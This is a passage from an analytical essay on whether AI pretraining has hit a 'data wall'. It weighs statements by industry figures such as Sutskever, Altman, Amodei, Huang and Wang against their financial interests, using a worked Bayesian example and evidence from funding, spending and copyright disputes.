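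Sutskever makes the strongest objection to the index. Benchmarks need answers that can be scored, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks with such answers, so an index built from benchmarks may rise faster than general usefulness. The index therefore cannot settle his dispute with Amodei, which is about tasks that are hard to score. But the people who reported a slowdown in 2024 were mostly judging by performance on coding questions and other hard tests, and on such measures the claim that progress has halted has been wrong so far.

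The same 24 points provide very little evidence about the other claims. A developer that ran out of new human text in December 2024 could still have raised its score by filtering the text it had, building more RL tasks and letting its models reason for longer. The exhaustion claim would be true of that developer, but the index would not show it. The constraint claim concerns what limits pretraining, and the index mixes the effects of pretraining with those of every later stage. Testing it would require comparing the losses of two pretraining runs with the same compute and methods but different amounts of fresh text. Academic groups have done this with small models, but OpenAI and Google have published no such comparison for GPT-4.5, Gemini 3 or Astra.

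## What the speakers stood to gain

OpenAI and Google have not published the measurements that would show whether data limits their pretraining, so outsiders have had to rely on what people in the industry say. Nearly all of those people had money or a reputation at stake. Booth wrote in November 2024 that "competing interests on all sides" made the truth hard to work out. These interests are a reason to weigh each speaker's claims separately and to be careful about what an interest proves about a claim.

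### What an interest proves

A speaker may make a statement because they stand to gain from it. To show this, a critic needs some reason to think the speaker would have said something different without that interest. The critic can be right about the motive even when the statement is true.

A speaker's financial interest in a claim does not show that the claim is false. Nvidia profits when people believe that larger training runs produce better models, and Hoffmann and colleagues found in 400 training runs that they do, given enough text.

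What an interest can do is lower a statement's weight as evidence. The weight depends on how much likelier the speaker was to make the statement if it was true than if it was false. The numbers here are invented. A listener thinks it equally likely that there is a wall and that there isn't. A chief executive who is raising money would deny a wall with probability 0.9 if there were none, and with probability 0.8 if there were one. Once he has denied it, the probability that there is no wall is

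0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent.

An engineer at the same company rarely speaks in public. She would deny a data wall with probability 0.4 if there were none and 0.05 if there were one, so her denial changes the listener's belief much more.

| What the listener hears | Probability if there is no wall | Probability if there is a wall | Listener's belief in "no wall", starting from 50 per cent |
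|---|---|---|---|
| The executive denies a wall | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53 per cent |
| The engineer denies a wall | 0.4 | 0.05 | 89 per cent |
| The executive does not deny it | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33 per cent |

An executive's failure to deny a wall is stronger evidence than his denial, because it is less expected. Even ten such executives, each deciding independently, would bring the listener's confidence only to 76 per cent, which is still below what the one engineer achieved. Real executives court the same investors and read each other's posts, so ten real denials are weaker evidence than that.

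Nobody can measure these probabilities for Altman or Sutskever, but their finances at the time give a rough idea of whether they would have said the same thing either way.

### Sutskever and the smaller laboratory

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Sutskever's company, was three months old when it raised $1 billion in September 2024. Verdict's *OpenAI co-founder’s new venture raises $1bn to develop safe AI* (2024) lists Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital among the investors. According to Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion*, the round valued SSI at $5 billion, and the company had no revenue. OpenAI's revenue that year was nearly $4 billion, and Anthropic got $4 billion from Amazon in a single deal in November.

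Booth pointed out that if larger training runs stopped producing gains, that "would conveniently help level the playing field" for SSI, which had less money and fewer chips than its rivals. SSI had little hope of keeping up as long as larger runs kept producing gains.

SSI's value rose quickly after the NeurIPS talk. Eight weeks later, Reuters reported that the company was discussing funding at a valuation of $20 billion or more. By 18 February, Fortune (2025), citing Bloomberg, put the figure at $30 billion, with one investor planning to put in $500 million. Reuters attributed the investors' enthusiasm to Sutskever's reputation and to a new approach he had said almost nothing about in public, though the talk may have helped.

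Sutskever's stake in SSI probably doesn't explain his doubts about pretraining, because the doubts came first. In March 2023, while he was still at OpenAI, the company most identified with scaling, he told Patel that tokens would run out one day. Reuters also credits him with founding the team there whose work led to the reasoning models. He was therefore looking beyond pretraining when his employer had the most to gain from it, and his doubts probably led him to SSI.

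The timing of Sutskever's remarks does fit what he stood to gain, since he called the supply of data "still quite good" while at OpenAI and announced the peak only after he had left. But the remarks were 21 months apart. At the growth rate that Villalobos and colleagues measured, datasets would have more than quadrupled in that time, which is enough to explain the change of tone.

Sutskever's circumstances have since changed, which allows a rough test of the charge that he was making a virtue of having few chips. In November 2025, with SSI valued at $32 billion, he told Patel that it had raised $3 billion and had "sufficient compute to prove" that its approach was correct. That is the closest he has come to answering the charge. In July 2026, Nvidia took a stake in SSI for an undisclosed sum. The laboratory still had no product, but it expected the deal to multiply its compute by ten within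 twelve months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put SSI's total funding at $7 billion.

A founder with ten times the compute has less reason to play down its importance. Yet The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* quotes Sutskever as saying that SSI's research would concentrate on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", the same case for new ideas he had been making since 2024. This counts slightly in his favour, but only slightly, since just a few months have passed. The deal also didn't force him to contradict himself, because he had already told Patel that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers".

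### Altman, Amodei and Huang

In early 2025 OpenAI was in talks to double its valuation to $300 billion, Reuters reported, and it forecast that revenue would nearly triple to $11.6 billion. Investors at that price were paying for models that did not exist yet. OpenAI's need for money explains what Altman said better than his own pay does, at least in 2024. He held no equity in the company, and its latest tax filing put his compensation at $76,001 (Heath, 2024, *Is AI hitting a wall?*). His post, "There is no wall", is close to the invented executive's denial, and he would very likely have posted it whether or not there was a wall.

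He had admitted at an investment conference in 2023 that OpenAI would run out of content to train on. That admission was less predictable, so it deserves more weight, but not much more, because he offered synthetic data as the solution in the same remarks.

Amodei said in November 2024 that if Anthropic could not produce more powerful models, then "we've failed deeply as a company". He told the San Francisco conference that nothing would slow down. Heath, who was there, noted the new money from Amazon and observed that Amodei "didn't have much to back up this assertion". When the interviewer pressed him about the overdue Opus model, Amodei promised better models "every some number of months", and the audience chuckled. Anthropic also gave no figures when it said it had seen no deviations from scaling laws.

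However, Amodei believed in scaling before he had a stake in Anthropic. Newcomer reported that he reminded the same audience he had been "among the first to document the scaling laws", work he did at OpenAI. Like Sutskever, he seems to have founded his company because of what he already believed. People who believe in scaling start companies that pursue it, so their beliefs and interests would match even if they were always honest. The match by itself is therefore not evidence of bias.

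Spending might be a better guide to belief than speech, because a company that buys chips on a false theory loses the money. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) compares Amodei's plans for $50 billion of American data centres with the $200 billion that Amazon meant to spend in 2026 alone. In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei why he was not buying more, given that he expected "a country of geniuses" in a data centre within a year or two.

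Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but not about when the revenue would arrive. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at around $10 billion. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion, while fivefold growth would bring it to $250 billion. Data centres take one to two years to build or reserve, and a company that had committed $1 trillion to computing on the first assumption would be $750 billion short on the second. "If I'm just off by a year", he said, the result is bankruptcy. He preferred to risk turning customers away, and he accused unnamed rivals of spending "because it sounds cool".

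His purchases are decent evidence that he meant what he said about progress, but hardly any evidence about whether good text was running out. A developer that had used up all the good text would still want chips for reinforcement learning, for rewriting the text it already had and for answering customers.

Huang's interest is the most obvious. The Economist wrote that "no company's fortunes are more intertwined with scaling laws than Nvidia" and that he plainly wanted to show scaling in the best light. He defended scaling laws on 20 November 2024 while presenting quarterly revenue of over $35 billion, up 94 per cent on the year before. He replied to the sceptics that "we need more compute whatever the approach is", citing o1's long reasoning as an example. At least half of Nvidia's installed chips were already being used to answer questions rather than train models.

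If Huang is right about that, Nvidia can do well whether or not there is a data wall. He then had less motive to lie about one, but his defence of scaling is also very weak evidence against one, since he expected to sell chips either way. Nvidia's purchase of a stake in SSI, a laboratory whose founder thinks the age of scaling is over, fits this. The Decoder notes that the deal also took a customer from Google, whose chips SSI had mainly used until then.

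### Musk and Google

Musk owned both xAI and the social network X when he said that AI had used up human knowledge, and each gave him a reason to like the idea. xAI had started years after OpenAI and Google. If every company had run out of the same text, xAI's late start would matter less and its huge cluster in Memphis would matter more, because companies need chips to produce synthetic data. X supplied new writing that rivals could not freely take.

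The suggestion that Musk was promoting X's data does not fit what he said, because an owner advertising a private supply of human writing would be unlikely to tell marketing executives that only synthetic data could add to the stock. The suggestion that he was promoting xAI fits better but is undocumented. His public positions had also conflicted with his business plans before. Heath recalls that in March 2023 Musk was calling for a pause in AI development while hiring people to start xAI. The published sizes of training sets would count against his claim even if he had owned neither company.

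Jeff Dean based his doubts about a data shortage on unused video. His employer, Google, owns YouTube and would gain if video could replace text as training data. But he was also describing Google's own training data, which few outsiders could have seen. His colleague Sebastian Borgeaud, who had the same access, said that same month that data had become limited, so Google's ownership of YouTube cannot explain both remarks.

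### People who sell data

A data wall would benefit companies that sell training data. Alexandr Wang's Scale AI helped OpenAI, Meta and others train their models. In November 2024 he said that pretraining on internet data had hit a wall. In Heath's account, he added that laboratories would need new types of data, because the internet holds "shockingly little" about how people carry out tasks and what they think as they do so. In a December television report carried by Newsio (2024), he dismissed synthetic data, the main alternative to his product, as a stopgap. All three opinions suited Scale AI. His claim about what the internet lacks is also easy to check, and it is plausible because few people write down each step of their office work.

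Smaller vendors use the data wall more openly in their advertising. On its website, SuperAnnotate, which sells tools for preparing training data, describes the disappointing results of Orion and Gemini, then asks how companies can "break through the data wall" and recommends using the data they already own.

AI companies' spending on data is better evidence than data vendors' claims, because the companies would rather not pay. ddkang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* added up the reported computing costs of six leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and estimated that the industry spent about 3.1 times as much on data labelling. This comparison overstates the relative spending on data, since it counts the computing for particular models but not the experiments around them. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's research computing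 in 2024, some $5 billion, gives an idea of how much is left out. Developers were still clearly paying a great deal for human work, but most of the money went on example answers, ratings and tasks for the later stages of training, so it is little evidence either way about a shortage of text for pretraining.

In July 2026 Will Depue, in *A Stargate for Data*, called for a data collection effort on the scale of Stargate, the giant American programme of AI data centres. He wrote that developers would soon reach the limits of public text and were also running short of hard tasks for reinforcement learning. He expected them to spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Spending on outside vendors was then about $7 billion, so it would have to grow fourteenfold, nearly doubling every year. He described only growth of more than tenfold as "quite reasonable", and a tenfold increase would bring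 spending to $70 billion.

In his post, Depue names no employer and discloses no investments. He mentions "personal experience" of how much the quality of purchased data varies, so he has presumably worked with it. He is openly enthusiastic about labelling companies as businesses. He argues that by the time AI developers no longer need data, it will probably be "over for everything else too", which would make the vendors among the last companies to lose their value. That reads like investment advice, but his main argument does not depend on it. He points out that models are weakest in fields where the web has little material and records are private or were never made, such as much of accounting and medicine, and a better learning method could not recover information that no one recorded.

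The strongest objection to Depue came from a reader, who replied to the post that companies with valuable private data would be foolish to hand it over because their rivals would benefit. The reader wanted models that learn on the job inside each customer's systems. If that worked, AI could spread through the economy without anyone collecting the data centrally, and Depue's $100 billion figure would be much too high.

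Andrew Ho has a commercial interest, but he seems to have acquired it because of his beliefs. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he left OpenAI after eight months, convinced that language models generalise poorly because most economically useful skills hardly appear in their training data. He now builds datasets for bioinformatics and laboratory work, and like Depue he expects developers to spend more than $100 billion on training data. He gave up a job at OpenAI to act on his view, so there is little reason to doubt his sincerity. There is more reason to doubt his market forecast, because he now needs customers to share it. Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher, takes a similar view of the uneven progress of recent models, but puts his confidence at only about 40 per cent.

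### Investors and a critic

Marc Andreessen seemed to speak against his interest when he said on his firm's podcast, on 5 November 2024, that the leading AI models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". The firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was investing heavily in AI start-ups and in chips for them. According to Observer (2024), he reasoned that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had been far ahead of everyone else's models two years earlier, and that six models were now on a par with it.

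It is not clear that the remark went against Andreessen's interests. His firm, a16z, had just invested in SSI, which stood to gain from a ceiling, and start-ups that build products on other companies' models benefit when six suppliers compete to offer similar ones. Andreessen also takes a relaxed view of AI's dangers, which Amodei attacked at the San Francisco conference, and Booth said talk of a slowdown could push AI safety down the political agenda. a16z's *Marc Andreessen’s 2026 Outlook* explains that venture portfolios are built to back several conflicting outcomes at once. An investor with such a portfolio has no obvious reason to favour one outcome in public, but his listeners also cannot assume that any opinion he gives goes against his interests.

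The reasoning was also weak, because six companies can reach the same level when the laggards catch up, even if none has hit a limit. Depue offers another explanation, that they had all trained on largely the same internet data.

By April 2026 Andreessen sounded different. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarises a conversation in which he compared AI's scaling laws to Moore's law, discussed breakthroughs in reasoning and coding, and expected a shortage of compute. His firm's business had not changed, but the models had improved a great deal, which explains his change of tone better than money does. The firm has disagreed with the vendors about the value of data. In June 2024 a16z's *The State of AI with Marc & Ben* (2024) presented its founders' view that data is overrated as something to sell, a convenient opinion for investors in companies that would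 have to buy it.

Gary Marcus had no AI laboratory to finance, but his reputation depended on a wall, which he had predicted in 2022, and he had a recent book critical of the industry. He wrote in Fortune that the field had been "absolutely furious" with him and that he "always knew" the gains from scaling could not last. Someone so committed would probably announce a wall on thin evidence, so his announcement in November 2024 was weak evidence for one, just as Altman's denial was weak evidence against. His prediction deserves more credit than his announcement, because he made it when it was unpopular and before the disappointing reports. But the prediction was hard to prove wrong because he gave no date. He told Booth, "I didn't know exactly when it would happen".

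### What developers say about text in copyright disputes

AI developers talk about text differently when its owners want payment. In December 2023 OpenAI told a House of Lords committee that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material, because copyright covers nearly everything people write. That argument helps a company seeking permission to use text without a licence. A year later, at the DealBook Summit, Altman presented synthetic data as a way to add to the supply of training data, which helps when a company is raising capital.

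They are consistent with each other. OpenAI's evidence was about access to existing text, and a company may need all of that text without needing more. The filing undercuts any claim that models could do without human writing, but it does not show whether the supply has run short. OpenAI would have had the same reason to ask for access whether it had used a tenth of the web or all of it.

In court, developers have a reason to argue that any particular text is worth very little. Meta, sued by Richard Kadrey and other authors, argued in 2025 that no single book of theirs had economic value as training data. This too is compatible with what OpenAI told the Lords. Under the Chinchilla formula, removing one book from 15 trillion tokens changes the loss by an amount too small to measure, while removing every copyrighted page would badly damage the model. Because the argument holds only for books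 taken one at a time, it does not settle what a developer should pay.

Owners of text have the opposite interest, because they can charge more for a licence when buyers believe text is scarce. Some developers now pay for text or go to some trouble to get it. Depue gives Anthropic's project to scan books as an example and expects more such purchases. The project is modest evidence that good free text was running short, since Anthropic judged the extra text to be worth the cost. But books may be better than the web pages that remain, in which case a company with plenty of web text would want them too.

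### How well interests predict what people said

On the future of AI as a whole, the speakers' statements matched their interests almost perfectly. Sutskever, Musk, Altman, Amodei, Huang and Wang disagreed about pretraining and data, but all expected rapid progress to continue, and each ran a company that would have lost most of its value if it hadn't. Among people with money in AI, Andreessen came closest to being an exception when he spoke of a "ceiling", but he kept investing. The six leaders' agreement therefore adds little evidence against a halt in progress, and the test scores since 2024 are much stronger evidence.

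The speakers' financial interests tell us very little about their positions on the data wall. Musk and Altman both ran laboratories that needed enormous sums, but Musk said that human knowledge had run out and Altman said there was no wall. Wang sold data and Sutskever had no product on sale, yet both thought that pretraining in its old form was finished. Microsoft had more money in OpenAI than any other backer, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not join those who denied there was a wall.

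Some people also spoke against their employers' interest. Jack Clark of Anthropic acknowledged that larger models had been gaining less on hard benchmarks. The team that pretrained GPT-4.5 described its shortage of data in a video that OpenAI published. OpenAI gained little from such a remark while promoting its largest model, although the researchers may have enjoyed describing a harder problem than their predecessors faced. The team and Borgeaud had also seen the training data, which Wang, Marcus and Andreessen had not, and they reported a shortage that they were working around.
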